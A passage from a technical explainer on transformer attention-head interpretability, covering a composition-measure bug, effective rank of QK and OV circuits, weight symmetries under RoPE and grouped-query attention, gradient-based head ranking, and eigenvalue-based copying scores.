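Elhage and colleagues made this mistake in one diagram of their own paper. The diagram showed how strongly each second-layer head of a two-layer model reads what each first-layer head has written, which the paper calls composition. For the later head's keys, the measure is the Frobenius norm of W_QK (later head) times W_OV (earlier head), divided by the norms of the two matrices. With 1 for the earlier head and 2 for the later one, the numerator went wrong like this:

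```
intended:   || W_Q2^T W_K2 W_O1 W_V1 ||_F
computed:   || W_K2 W_O1 W_V1 W_Q2^T ||_F   (or another such rotation)
```

Their library for low-rank matrices moved factors from one end of a product to the other to save computation. This preserves the trace and the nonzero eigenvalues, but it can change the singular values. They suspect that whoever wrote the code mistakenly applied the eigenvalue rule to singular values.

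The faulty number puts W_V1 next to W_Q2^T, so it is large only if the later head's query reads the directions that the earlier head picks up. An induction head has this relation to the head that supplies its keys, because the earlier head copies each token's identity to the next position and the induction head compares the current token with that copy. The diagram therefore showed this connection strongly and filtered out most others.

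The paper had concluded from the original diagram that the only significant composition ran through the keys and involved a single first-layer head. The corrected diagram keeps that connection and adds more, mainly that two of the induction heads also rely on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. The account of how induction heads work still holds, but the model's other heads are less independent of each other than the paper had claimed. The bug in the original diagram affected no others.

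### Measuring how much rank the weights have

A matrix can have rank 64 even when a few directions account for nearly all of its effect. If its singular values are 10, 1, 1 and 1, its rank is 4, but the first direction accounts for 97% of the sum of their squares. Researchers therefore use an effective rank, which gives little or no weight to small singular values. One common version counts how many of the largest singular values are needed to reach a fixed share of the total.

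Measured rank depends heavily on the definition used. *Spectral Degeneration of Self-Attention under Isotropic Score Geometry* (2026) measured GPT-2's attention patterns on texts of 1,024 tokens. The median rank was 314 by an effective rank and 1.18 by the stable rank, which divides the sum of all squared singular values by the largest squared singular value.

The bound of 64 applies to the scores before softmax, and softmax can raise the rank, so the figure of 314 doesn't violate it. For example, a table of scores with rows (0, 0) and (0, 1) has rank 1. After softmax, its rows are (0.5, 0.5) and (0.27, 0.73), and its rank is 2.

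Most measurements of the weights find that heads use much of their available rank. In GPT-2 Small, *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* finds that the mean effective rank of each type of weight matrix is fairly close to the maximum of 64, though some heads are noticeably lower, especially in W_O.

*Low-Rank Key Value Attention* (O'Neill, Clancy and colleagues, 2026) reports an effective rank of 98.9% for standard attention in a model with 2.5 billion parameters, or 94.0% after subtracting the average over heads. The paper treats each head's W_QK as one long vector and counts how many independent directions the 18 heads of a layer span. These percentages therefore measure how much the heads differ from each other, though they are easy to mistake for the rank of a single head.

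The drop to 94.0% also means little. Subtracting the average from 18 vectors leaves at most 17 independent ones, so the highest possible figure is 94.4%. In the smaller model, with 6 heads per layer, the figure is 82.4% and the ceiling is 83.3%. Heads with random weights would also score close to the ceiling, since large random matrices are nearly at right angles.

### Measuring how much rank real text uses

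A head's attention scores can have low rank even when the singular values of W_QK are all equal. Suppose W_QK is the 2 by 2 identity, whose singular values are both 1, and every token vector in a text is a multiple of (1, 1). The table of scores then has rank 1, because no token vector has a component along (1, −1).

*Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention* (2026) compares the two ranks for every head in five models. It computes one from the singular values of the query-key matrix and the other from the scores before softmax on 256-token passages from Dickens, Darwin, Shakespeare, the King James Bible and Adam Smith. In the three models with a d_head of 128, the median head has an effective rank of 66 to 75 in its weights but 10 or 11 on text. The passages are long enough for the scores to reach rank 128, so their length does not explain the gap. But all five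 texts are older works in English, and computer code or a mix of languages might use more directions.

A direction that contributes little to the scores could still matter to the model's answers, and the way to find out is to remove it. Sanyal and colleagues do this with the SVD of W_QK, whose rank-1 pieces they call modes. They score a mode by combining its singular value with how much real tokens vary along its two directions, one for the destination and one for the source (whether these directions mean anything is a separate matter):

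```
importance = σ · sqrt( variance on query side · variance on key side )
```

They then keep the fewest modes that cover a chosen share of the total importance. In the last four layers of RoBERTa-base, a 2019 model with a d_head of 64, covering 90%, 80% and 70% of the total took an average of 49, 38 and 29 modes per head. Cutting to an average of 29 modes per head lowered the model's score on a question-answering test only from 83.01 to 82.85, so heads in these layers seem to need less than half of their QK rank for this task.

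Cutting other layers lowered the score much more. With the same 70% threshold, it fell to 77.06 when they cut the first four layers and to 52.23 when they cut the middle four. Llama-2-7B, released in 2023 and the most recent language model they tested, showed a similar contrast at the 90% threshold. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 5.47 to 5.58 when they cut layers 8 to 11 and to 8.11 when they cut layers 4 to 7.

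The discarded modes are not necessarily unused rank. Sanyal and colleagues argue that a mode along which tokens don't vary adds a constant to every score, which softmax ignores. This is true when the keys don't vary, but if only the queries are constant, the mode gives every destination the same preference among sources. For example, with a singular value of 1, a query component of 1 at every destination, and key components of 0 and 3 at two sources, the mode alone would produce attention weights of 0.05 and 0.95. The importance formula gives this mode a score of zero because its query variance is zero, yet a head that always attends to the first token could depend on such a mode.

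The score is also an unreliable guide to which layers are safe to cut. The paper presents layers 6 to 8 of ViT-B, an image classifier, as the most redundant. But judging by the computation saved, its formula discarded over three times as many modes in layers 0 to 2, and accuracy was only slightly lower (77.22%, compared with 77.94% for layers 6 to 8 and 81.08% before any cut).

All of this concerns the QK side, but *AttSVD* (Abdali, Ko and Cameron, 2026) covers both sides. It compresses the keys and values that a model stores while it processes a prompt. It weights the keys by the queries matched against them and the values by the attention they receive, then keeps enough directions to retain a set share of the squared size. In Phi-4-14B, which has a d_head of 128, retaining 99.7% took about 65 directions for the keys and about 127 for the values. The average score on LongBench, a set of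 long-text tasks, was 36.5 with compression and 36.7 without.

A head's OV circuit thus seems to use nearly all of its available rank, and its QK circuit about half. But the threshold is strict, and by default the method sets a layer's rank by the head that needs the most dimensions, so a typical head may need fewer.

Both studies also find that the size of a singular value is a poor guide to how much its direction matters. When Abdali and colleagues cut keys and values to 64 directions by singular value alone, the LongBench average fell to 31.0, compared with 36.0 when they used their weighting. Sanyal and colleagues ranked modes by singular value alone in the middle layers of RoBERTa-base. On a second question-answering test, the model scored 20.73, compared with 59.77 for their own ranking, even though ranking by singular value generally kept about ten more modes per head.

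### Whether heads would benefit from more rank

The rank bound first drew attention as a limitation. For a text of n tokens, a head's scores form an n by n table of rank at most d_head, so a single head can't produce every possible table once n exceeds d_head. *Low-rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models* (Bhojanapalli et al., 2020) studied this limitation. Sanyal and colleagues see their result as complementary, because real data often leaves part of the available rank unused.

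O'Neill and colleagues tested how much rank heads need by training models from scratch. In their design, all heads in a layer share one unrestricted key matrix and one unrestricted value matrix, and each head adds its own correction of rank at most half of d_head. At 2.5 billion parameters, this design reached a test loss of 2.376, compared with 2.389 for standard attention. Heads evidently don't need fully independent keys and values, but each can still read with full rank through the shared part, so the result doesn't show that a smaller d_head would be enough.

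The number of directions a head needs may also depend on the length of the text. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) compares models of 0.6 billion parameters with a d_head of 128, 256 and 512, on inputs of up to 32,000 tokens, and concludes that d_head matters for long-context retrieval. A head that needs 10 directions to score 256 tokens of Dickens may need many more to single out one passage among thousands.

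## Why only the products are meaningful

Each attention head in GPT-2 Small compresses what it reads into queries, keys and values of 64 numbers each. The individual numbers generally don't have a meaning of their own, because many different choices of W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O give exactly the same head. The numbers differ between these choices, but W_QK and W_OV stay the same.

### Inserting a matrix between the factors

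Take any invertible d_head × d_head matrix M and change the query and key weights like this:

```
W_Q → M^{-T} W_Q        W_K → M W_K

(M^{-T} W_Q)^T (M W_K) = W_Q^T M^{-1} M W_K = W_Q^T W_K
```

Here M^{-T} is the transpose of M's inverse. The two changes cancel, so the attention scores stay the same on every text. Similarly, for any invertible N, changing W_V to N W_V and W_O to W_O N^{-1} leaves the product W_O W_V unchanged. M and N can be chosen independently because the head never takes a dot product of a query or key with a value.

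The toy head makes this easy to check. Let M = [[2, 1], [0, 1]], for which M^{-T} = [[0.5, 0], [−0.5, 1]]. The nonzero queries and keys become:

| Vector | Original | With M inserted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| query of token 0 | (3, 0) | (1.5, −1.5) |
| query of token 1 | (0, 3) | (0, 3) |
| key of token 2 | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| key of token 3 | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |

Token 0 still scores 1.5·2 − 1.5·0 = 3 with token 2 and 1.5·1 − 1.5·1 = 0 with token 3. Token 1 still scores 0 and 3 with those tokens. If N is the same matrix, the value of token 2 changes from (0, 1) to (1, 1), but the new W_O maps it to (0, 0, 1, −1), the same vector the head wrote before.

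*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) lists these symmetries for every head, along with one that acts on whole heads. Swapping two heads in a layer leaves the layer's output unchanged, as long as all four of their weight matrices are swapped together. A head's number is therefore only a label, and the 12 heads in a layer of GPT-2 Small could be numbered in about 479 million equivalent ways.

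### Counting the redundant numbers

In GPT-2 Small, W_Q and W_K hold 49,152 numbers each, or 98,304 together. Their product, a 768 × 768 matrix of rank 64, has only 94,208 free numbers. Its 64 independent columns take 768 × 64 = 49,152 numbers. Each of the other 704 columns is a combination of those 64, which takes another 704 × 64 = 45,056 coefficients. The difference of 4,096 is 64², the number of entries in M.

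The match is no accident, because M accounts for all of the redundancy in the factors. Suppose W_Q' and W_K' are another pair with the same product, and all four matrices have rank 64. Multiplying both versions of the product by W_Q' from the left and solving for W_K' gives:

```
W_K' = (W_Q' W_Q'^T)^{-1} (W_Q' W_Q^T) W_K
```

So W_K' is W_K multiplied by a 64 × 64 matrix, which serves as M. This matrix must be invertible, since W_K' would otherwise have a lower rank.

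W_V and W_O have the same redundancy, so 8,192 of the 196,608 degrees of freedom in a head's weights, about 4%, have no effect on what it computes. Karbevski and Mijoski (2026), in *W_K, W_V is Probably All You Need*, count the redundancy on the QK side for a whole layer as 12 × 64² = 49,152 numbers in GPT-2 Small. They also trained GPT-style models in which the joint query matrix of all heads in a layer is the identity. This removes 768² = 589,824 weights per layer, 12 times as many as M can absorb. Removing the rest depends on changing the basis of the residual stream between layers, and their proofs for multi-head models cover only simplified designs without layer normalization. In full models, with an adjusted scaling of the scores, a version with 117 million parameters matched the loss of a standard one with 124 million. They leave repeated runs with different random seeds to future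 work.

### Coordinates without a fixed meaning

A vector space in a network has a privileged basis if the architecture treats its coordinate axes differently from other directions. MLP neurons are the standard example. The network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron's value separately, so mixing the neurons before that step changes the output, and it makes sense to ask what a single neuron responds to. Elhage and colleagues say tokens and attention patterns also have a privileged basis. Queries, keys and values in their models do not, because M or N can turn any coordinate into a mixture of all 64.

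The pattern in a plot of one query coordinate across many texts therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of M. Lengths and angles can also change with M. In the toy head, the keys of tokens 2 and 3 are perpendicular in the original weights and at 45 degrees after inserting M, so the cosine similarity of two keys is not a property of the head. Rotations would preserve lengths and angles, but M doesn't have to be a rotation.

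The singular values of a single factor also depend on M. Those of the toy W_Q are 3 and 3 originally, and about 3.43 and 1.31 with M inserted. If W_Q has full rank, some M makes its rows perpendicular unit vectors. W_Q then has the highest possible effective rank, and all the unevenness in the singular values is in W_K. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* reports effective ranks for separate weight matrices in GPT-2 Small, so these values partly reflect how training happened to divide each product. But the subspace that W_Q reads from is the same for every M, because M^{-T} only recombines the rows of W_Q.

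Elhage and colleagues' faulty composition measure was also unsound for this reason. Inserting M in the later head changes the matrix inside the norm to M W_K2 W_O1 W_V1 W_Q2^T M^{-1}. The Frobenius norm of this matrix depends on M, but its eigenvalues don't, which is why eigenvalues are useful for describing a head.

The residual stream has a similar freedom in models without layer normalization, but using it means changing every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream. If we multiply all residual stream vectors by an invertible matrix B, W_QK becomes B^{-T} W_QK B^{-1} and W_OV becomes B W_OV B^{-1}. The embeddings and unembeddings change too, and the changes cancel in the full QK and full OV circuits. The entries of these vocabulary tables are therefore better candidates for interpretation than the entries of the 768 × 768 matrices W_QK and W_OV.

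### Architectures that restrict the choice

Many newer models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which splits queries and keys into two-dimensional planes and rotates each plane by an angle proportional to position, at its own rate. A rotation R, which depends on the distance between the two tokens, then sits between the factors, so M leaves the scores unchanged only if M^{-1} R M = R at every distance.

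An M with this property can't mix planes that rotate at different speeds. Within each plane it has to commute with rotations, so it must have the form [[a, −b], [b, a]], which rotates and rescales the plane. This leaves two free numbers per plane. With a d_head of 64, there are 32 planes and 64 free numbers, compared with 4,096 without RoPE.

The M from the toy example fails this test. Suppose the distance between tokens 0 and 2 turns the key a quarter turn counterclockwise relative to the query. When token 0 attends to token 2, the original key (1, 0) becomes (0, 1), and its score with the query (3, 0) is 0. With M inserted, the key (2, 0) becomes (0, 2), and its score with the query (1.5, −1.5) is −3.

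RoPE thus fixes which plane is which, but not the two coordinates inside each plane. For a given query and key, every allowed M preserves the angle between their parts in a plane and the product of those parts' lengths. This makes it possible to measure from the weights how much a head relies on position. RoPE doesn't rotate the values, so it doesn't restrict N.

In grouped-query attention, several heads share one W_K and one W_V to save memory, while each keeps its own W_Q and W_O. Changing the shared keys affects every head in the group, so all their query matrices have to change by the same M^{-T}. Nguyen and Montúfar (2026), in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, prove that the only remaining freedom is one M and one N per group, under assumptions that also apply to ordinary heads. A layer with 32 heads in 8 groups therefore has 8 such pairs instead of 32.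 Queries can also be compared within a group, because if two heads have equal queries at some position, those queries stay equal for every allowed M. With ordinary heads, each has its own M, so the same two queries could be made to differ.

Karbevski and Mijoski mention another restriction, which they say is no practical obstacle in many leading models. These models normalize each query and key before taking the dot product. Dividing by length rules out any M that stretches some directions more than others. If the normalization also multiplies each coordinate by its own learned gain, then for almost any gains M can do little more than reorder the coordinates and flip their signs, so queries and keys in such a model have a privileged basis. Normalization also means the score is no longer bilinear in the two residual stream vectors, so W_QK alone doesn't determine it.

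### Constants that softmax removes

Inserting M doesn't change W_QK, but even some changes to W_QK have no effect on the head's behavior. In the toy head, adding 5 to all four entries of row 0 gives (5, 5, 8, 5). On the sequence 2, 3, 0, the scores at the last position are now 8, 5 and 5 instead of 3, 0 and 0, but the weights after softmax are still 0.909, 0.045 and 0.045. The new matrix still has rank 2, so a head with the same d_head can implement it. Reading the table literally would be misleading here, because token 0's score with itself has risen from 0 to 5 while its attention to itself hasn't changed.

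If a model adds the same vector u to every key, all the scores at a destination with query q change by the same amount, q · u, so the attention pattern stays the same. GPT-2 adds a learned constant vector to its keys, and this vector has no effect on attention.

GPT-2's W_K can also contain a constant of this kind. Layer normalization subtracts the mean before it applies the gains, so every vector that a head reads has the same dot product with one fixed vector c, whose entries are the reciprocals of the gains. Adding u c^T to W_K therefore adds the same vector to every key, which changes W_QK but not the model's output. Folding the layer norm into the weights removes this added term, because the mean-subtracting matrix C sends this direction to zero.

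Zhao and colleagues describe the corresponding freedom for any softmax that follows a weight matrix, and it applies to the unembedding too. Adding the same vector to every row of W_U shifts all logits at a position equally, which leaves the softmax output unchanged. Entries of the full OV circuit are therefore comparable only within a column, relative to the other possible next tokens.

A simple remedy is to subtract the mean of each row of the full QK circuit from that row, and the mean of each column of the full OV circuit from that column. In the toy head, the rows (0, 0, 3, 0) and (5, 5, 8, 5) both become (−0.75, −0.75, 2.25, −0.75). Using the mean is only a convention, though, and it weights rare tokens as heavily as common ones.

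### Whether behavior determines the products

Zhao and colleagues define identifiability as the extent to which a network's function determines its parameters. For attention, the question is whether two layers that always give the same output must have the same W_QK and W_OV in every head.

Nguyen and Montúfar prove that they must, under these conditions:

- All weight matrices have full rank, and no two heads in the layer have the same W_QK.
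- The two sets of weights are close to each other, which rules out swapping heads.
- The layer stands alone, with no mask and no position encoding.
- The outputs agree on sequences of every length made of arbitrary real vectors.

The proof subtracts one layer's output from the other's, which gives a sum of attention heads that is zero for every input. Tran and colleagues had shown in 2025 that if all the W_QK matrices in such a sum differ, the sum is zero only if every W_OV is zero. Since no head here has a W_OV of zero, each W_QK has to appear in both layers. The two heads that share a W_QK then combine into one term, whose W_OV is the difference between theirs. This difference must be zero, so the two heads have the same W_OV. The layers can therefore differ only in the choice of one M and one N for each head.

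The condition that the W_QK matrices differ is necessary. Two heads with the same W_QK always have the same attention pattern, so only the sum of their W_OV matrices affects the output. Any matrix could be subtracted from one W_OV and added to the other without changing the output, as long as both stay within the rank limit. This matters in practice if Elhage and colleagues are right that models sometimes use a second head with the same pattern to gain capacity.

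The theorem allows arbitrary real vectors as inputs, while the toy head takes only one-hot token vectors, so two different W_QK matrices can give the same attention in the toy head without contradicting the theorem. The entries of a one-hot vector always sum to 1, so adding 5 to a whole row of W_QK adds the same amount to every score. With arbitrary real vectors, no nonzero change to W_QK shifts all scores equally. Real text is closer to the toy case, since a head receives only the vectors that earlier layers produce. If those vectors never vary in some direction, we can't learn from the text what W_QK does in that direction. Zhao and colleagues call a transformation data-dependent when it preserves a network's output only on a given set of inputs. W_QK can thus contain entries that have never affected any output but could matter on unfamiliar text.

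Nguyen and Montúfar also ask which of the equivalent versions training reaches. Under gradient flow, an idealized form of training with infinitely small steps, the 64 × 64 matrix W_Q W_Q^T − W_K W_K^T never changes, so the random starting weights influence how the product splits into factors. Because this matrix is symmetric, keeping it constant imposes only 2,080 constraints, fewer than the 4,096 entries in M.

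A test of this with real training steps used a small character-level model, trained on Shakespeare for 20,000 updates. Many of the matrices that should stay constant drifted less than a control quantity. This was clearest for queries and keys, but for values and outputs in two layers it held only for the first 5,000 updates. The test used plain gradient descent, whereas developers usually train language models with optimizers such as AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately.

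### Gradients that depend on the factors

Researchers often judge a head's importance by the size of the loss gradient with respect to its weights. But the gradient with respect to W_Q or W_K depends on how their product is split between them. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) shows how much this can matter using the simplest kind of M, a single number c for each head. This choice is also compatible with RoPE and, if all heads in a group use the same c, with grouped queries.

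Multiplying W_Q by c and dividing W_K by c leaves the head unchanged but divides the gradient for W_Q by c and multiplies the gradient for W_K by c. If both gradients start with length 1, their combined length is about 1.41. With c = 10, it becomes about 10. Kim proves that choosing a suitable c for each head can put the heads in any order of gradient size, as long as none of the gradients is zero, because rescaling can increase a head's gradient size without limit.

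Kim then measured the effect in models trained for GLUE, a collection of English language tasks. In each of 66 comparisons, Kim rescaled the heads in one layer by different amounts, checked that no prediction changed, and ranked the heads by gradient size before and after. In the median comparison, only one of the top three heads stayed in the top three.

In another test, Kim removed the 15% of heads with the smallest gradients across a whole model, ranking them once with the original weights and once with the rescaled weights. The largest effect came from ELECTRA, a text model, on SST-2, a task with two possible answers (positive or negative). The two rankings agreed on 18 of the 22 heads to remove. Accuracy was 50.92%, close to chance, with the original weights' ranking and 94.84% with the rescaled weights' ranking, so the arbitrary rescaling happened to help in this case.

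Kim chose these scales to expose the problem, and the public models in the study were much less uneven. Balancing the sizes of their paired matrices took factors between 0.837 and 1.077. In tests on DistilBERT, a smaller text model, the top three heads overlapped by 79% on average under mild rescaling and 51% under aggressive rescaling. On another task, however, mild rescaling of W_V and W_O still produced an accuracy gap of 17.89 percentage points after pruning. This problem can also arise in practice, because some compression methods rescale weights without changing the model's function, and a later step may then rank components by gradient.

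The problem affects only gradients with respect to weights or to internal quantities that the rescaling changes. Input attributions are safe because gradients with respect to the model's input depend only on the function the model computes. Switching a head off and measuring the effect is also safe, and in all 66 comparisons this picked the same top three heads before and after rescaling. Multiplying the norm of each weight matrix by the norm of its gradient cancels c but not a general M, though Kim gives a more elaborate score that cancels M too. Balancing the weights before measuring also made the rankings agree, although removing the heads that both rankings chose could still damage the model.

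## Detecting copying heads from eigenvalues

The full OV circuit of a real head is too large to read entry by entry. When Elhage and colleagues searched the OV circuits of their one-layer models for the largest entries, they mostly found copying, where attending to a token raises the logit of that token and, to a lesser extent, of similar ones. To find copying heads automatically, they built a single number from the eigenvalues of W_U W_OV W_E.

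### What a positive eigenvalue means

An eigenvector of the full OV circuit is a list v with one number per vocabulary token, such that:

```
W_U W_OV W_E v = λ v
```

The matrix maps tokens to logits. Both have one entry per vocabulary token, so an input vector can be compared with its output. An eigenvector v is a weighted mix of tokens as an input and a set of logit changes as an output. If its eigenvalue λ is a positive real number, the mix raises the logits of its own tokens in the same proportions.

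In the toy head each token's vector is one-hot, so W_OV is the full OV circuit. Its eigenvectors are (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1), with eigenvalue 2, and (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), with eigenvalue 0. Each token's vector is a sum of multiples of these eigenvectors. For example, token 0 is half of (1, 1, 0, 0) plus half of (1, −1, 0, 0). The head deletes the first part and doubles the second, so attending to token 0 writes (1, −1, 0, 0), which raises token 0's logit and lowers token 1's.

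An eigenvector usually has entries of both signs, so it describes two opposed sets of tokens. Here is a head that tracks gender, with sources as columns and next tokens as rows:

```
        he  his  she  her
he       1    1   -1   -1
his      1    1   -1   -1
she     -1   -1    1    1
her     -1   -1    1    1
```

Its only nonzero eigenvalue is 4, with eigenvector (1, 1, −1, −1). Attending to any of the four words raises the logits of both words of the same gender and lowers those of the other two. Elhage and colleagues give male and female words, or singular and plural words, as examples of such opposed sets.

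The opposition follows from softmax, which ignores the column means of the full OV circuit. Once we subtract those means, every column sums to zero, and so does every weighted sum of columns. Since λv is a weighted sum of columns, the entries of v must sum to zero for any nonzero λ, so some must be positive and some negative.

### The eigenvalue copying score

The score compares the sum of the eigenvalues with the sum of their sizes:

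```
score = (λ_1 + λ_2 + ...) / (|λ_1| + |λ_2| + ...)
```

The sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their absolute values is +1 if all nonzero eigenvalues are positive real numbers and −1 if they are all negative. A value of −1 suggests that the head suppresses the tokens it attends to. For the toy head, the ratio is (2 + 2) / (2 + 2) = +1. In GPT-2 Small, a head has at most 64 nonzero eigenvalues, which an analyst can compute from the 64 by 64 matrix W_V W_E W_U W_O.

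Complex eigenvalues of a real matrix come in pairs a + bi and a − bi, and each pair rotates and rescales a plane of token combinations. The imaginary parts cancel in the score's numerator, so the pair adds 2a there and 2√(a² + b²) to the denominator. A head whose only nonzero eigenvalues were 1 + i and 1 − i would score 2 / 2.83, or 0.71. If they were i and −i, which give a quarter turn with no rescaling, the head would score 0.

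The sum of the eigenvalues equals the sum of the diagonal entries, and each diagonal entry is how much a token boosts its own logit. The score therefore has the same sign as the average self-boost. Ferrando and colleagues describe the test as counting the positive real eigenvalues, which can give a different answer. For example, if the eigenvalues are 10, −1, −1 and −1, only one of the four is positive, but the score is 7/13, or about +0.54.

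The ratio does not depend on the overall scale of the matrix. Shrinking W_O by a factor of 1,000 leaves the ratio unchanged, so a head that writes almost nothing can still score +1.

The score also depends on constants added to every logit, which softmax removes. If the toy head lowered every logit by a further 10 whenever it attended to token 0, the model's predictions would be the same, but the eigenvalues would become −10, 2, 2 and 0, and the score would fall from +1 to −0.43. Subtracting each column's mean before computing the eigenvalues avoids this.

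### Ten of twelve heads

A score has to be judged against what chance would produce, so Elhage and colleagues compare their heads with Ginibre matrices, whose entries are independent draws from a normal distribution. On average, these matrices have as many positive as negative eigenvalues, and many complex ones. The OV circuits of the group's randomly initialized models had much the same distribution of eigenvalues.

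For a 64 by 64 Ginibre matrix whose entries have variance 1, a rough calculation gives a typical score of about 0.02 above or below zero. The eigenvalues fill a disc of radius 8 almost evenly, so their sizes average about 5.3 and add up to about 340, while their sum is typically about 8 in absolute value. A trained head's matrix is a product of several matrices, so this figure is only a guide, but a score of 0.5 would be very unlikely by chance.

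In a one-layer model with 12 heads, Elhage and colleagues judged 10 to be significantly copying, and they reached the same conclusion by inspecting the expanded weights by hand. The QK circuits of these heads mostly attend to tokens that could plausibly come next, so the model repeats an earlier word where the current token makes it likely.

Some copying doesn't appear in the eigenvalues. GPT-style tokenizers often have a single token for a name with a space in front, such as " Ralph", but split the same name into "R" and "alph" when there is no space. Elhage and colleagues found heads that attend from "R" back to " Ralph" and raise the logit of "alph". In the full OV circuit, this is an off-diagonal entry in the column for " Ralph" and the row for "alph". A matrix with only that entry has no nonzero eigenvalues, even though the head completes a copy of the name.

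### Matching tokens on the QK side

The same method can test whether a head attends to tokens that match the current one. If v is an eigenvector of the full QK circuit M with eigenvalue λ, then:

```
v^T M v = λ (v · v)
```

If an eigenvalue λ is positive, its eigenvector, a mix of tokens, gets a positive score when it is both destination and source. A matrix with mostly positive eigenvalues therefore tends to give higher scores to sources that hold the same token as the destination. Elhage and colleagues call such a matrix the QK version of a copying matrix.

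The toy head pairs token 0 with token 2 and token 1 with token 3. No token matches itself, and all the eigenvalues of W_QK are 0, so the score is 0/0, which is undefined. As on the OV side, constants affect the score. Adding 5 to every entry of row 0 leaves attention unchanged but gives the matrix an eigenvalue of 5 and a score of +1. Subtracting each row's mean gives both versions a single nonzero eigenvalue of −1.5 and a score of −1. The negative sign is correct because the attention scores of tokens 0 and 1 with themselves are below their row means.

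Induction heads need a matching matrix, but not in their own full QK circuit. They match the current token against what an earlier head has written, so the relevant matrix runs through both heads:

```
W = W_E^T W_QK(induction head) W_OV(earlier head) W_E
```

Suppose W has 5s on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the text is "A B C A". Only "B" follows an earlier "A", so it scores 5 against the last "A" and the other three positions score 0. Softmax gives "B" an attention weight of 0.98. If the induction head's OV circuit copies, the head then raises the logit of "B".

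This account predicts positive eigenvalues for both W and the induction head's full OV circuit. Elhage and colleagues scored the second-layer heads of a two-layer model by how positive the eigenvalues of each matrix were, and all the induction heads had highly positive scores on both.

They considered whether the finding was circular, since they had selected these heads for how strongly the heads read the earlier head's output. They answered that a strong connection could just as well have had negative eigenvalues, and that the selection did not favor positive OV circuits. The bug in their composition measure weakens the first point slightly, because the faulty measure already favored heads with part of the matching structure. But the measure is based on norms, so reversing the sign of W_K would leave it unchanged while making every eigenvalue of W negative. The positive sign is therefore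 still evidence.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, turned the matching test into a measure they could apply throughout training. For each later head they:

1. measured how much each earlier head attends to the previous token on an example text,
2. computed W for the later head with each earlier head,
3. added up these matrices, weighted by the measurements from step 1, and
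4. took the sum of the eigenvalues.

This is a sum, not a ratio, so it grows with the size of the weights. In small models, it correlated well with a behavioral measure, the average attention from each token in a repeated random sequence to the tokens that followed its earlier occurrences.

Exact matching only partly describes these heads. In a comment published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported replacing an induction head's attention scores with a simple rule that attended to the first token and to the tokens that followed exact matches. This recovered about 65% of the loss difference that removing the head caused, and adding matches of two consecutive tokens recovered another 10%. His models were two-layer transformers without MLPs.

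*Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (2024) uses a different test on the weights, the strength of the diagonal of W_QK W_OV. This test avoids the embeddings because it doesn't extend the product to the vocabulary, but rotating the residual stream changes individual diagonal entries and preserves only their sum.

*A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) uses a number ρ that is low when a head depends little on the rotations of RoPE. In four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, the rank correlation between ρ and induction scores was between −0.55 and −0.74. The ten strongest induction heads were always in the lowest 7% to 30% of heads by ρ. Many other heads also have a low ρ, so a low ρ alone can't identify an induction head.

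### A score of +1 without copying

All positive eigenvalues don't guarantee that every token raises its own logit. Take this full OV circuit for a vocabulary of two tokens:

```
|  4   3 |
| -2  -1 |
```

Its eigenvalues are 1 and 2, so the score is +1. The second column shows that when the head attends to the second token, it raises the first token's logit by 3 and lowers the second token's own logit by 1.

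The eigenvectors are (1, −1) and (3, −2), which are only about 11 degrees apart. The second token, (0, 1), equals (3, −2) minus three copies of (1, −1), and these large parts almost cancel. The head doubles (3, −2) and leaves (1, −1) unchanged, so the parts no longer cancel in the same way and the result is (3, −1). This can't happen in a symmetric matrix, because its eigenvectors are at right angles. Each diagonal entry is then a sum of eigenvalues multiplied by squares, so it can't be negative if the eigenvalues are all positive.

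Subtracting the column means makes the head's behavior easier to see:

```
|  3   2 |
| -3  -2 |
```

The head pushes toward the first token whichever token it attends to, but it pushes a little harder when it attends to the first. The one remaining nonzero eigenvalue is therefore 1, and the score is still +1.

Any rank-1 matrix has this problem. It responds to one direction r and writes one direction w, and its only possible nonzero eigenvalue is r · w. The score is +1 whenever r · w is positive, even if r and w are almost at right angles and the head copies hardly anything. With 64 eigenvalues, such accidents partly average out, but the score is less reliable for a head that acts mainly through a few directions. One check is to compare the eigenvalues with the singular values. The centered matrix above has an eigenvalue of 1 but a singular value of about 5.1, so very little of its effect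 is copying.

Elhage and colleagues acknowledge the problem of nonorthogonal eigenvectors. They say positive eigenvalues indicate copying "on average" and treat them as strong evidence, but not proof.

### Other measures of copying

Elhage and colleagues also looked at the diagonal of the full OV circuit directly and asked how often a token raises its own logit more than any other, or is among the k most raised. All of these pointed toward copying in their models, but the measures can disagree:

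| Full OV circuit | Eigenvalue score | Tokens that raise their own logit | Tokens that raise their own logit most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toy head | +1 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Gender head | +1 | 4 of 4 | none (each ties with another) |
| Two-token counterexample | +1 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| One token raises itself by 100, 50 others lower themselves by 1 | +0.33 | 1 of 51 | 1 of 51 |

In the last row, a single token outweighs the other 50, which also makes the trace positive. Counting the boosted tokens reveals this, but it treats a boost of 0.01 the same as a boost of 10. The rank of the diagonal entry is the strictest test, and heads that copy a property shared by many words fail it. In a real vocabulary, a gender head would raise the logits of hundreds of words by similar amounts, so the attended word would rarely rank first.

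Wang and colleagues used a rank test for the heads in GPT-2 Small that copy names. They multiply the residual stream at a name by the head's OV matrix, convert the result to logits, and define the copy score as the share of samples in which that name is among the top five logits. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) applies the same score to models at different stages of training. The score is easy to interpret and uses realistic inputs, but it covers only names. A head that copies every name perfectly but does something else with the rest of the vocabulary might have an eigenvalue score close to zero.

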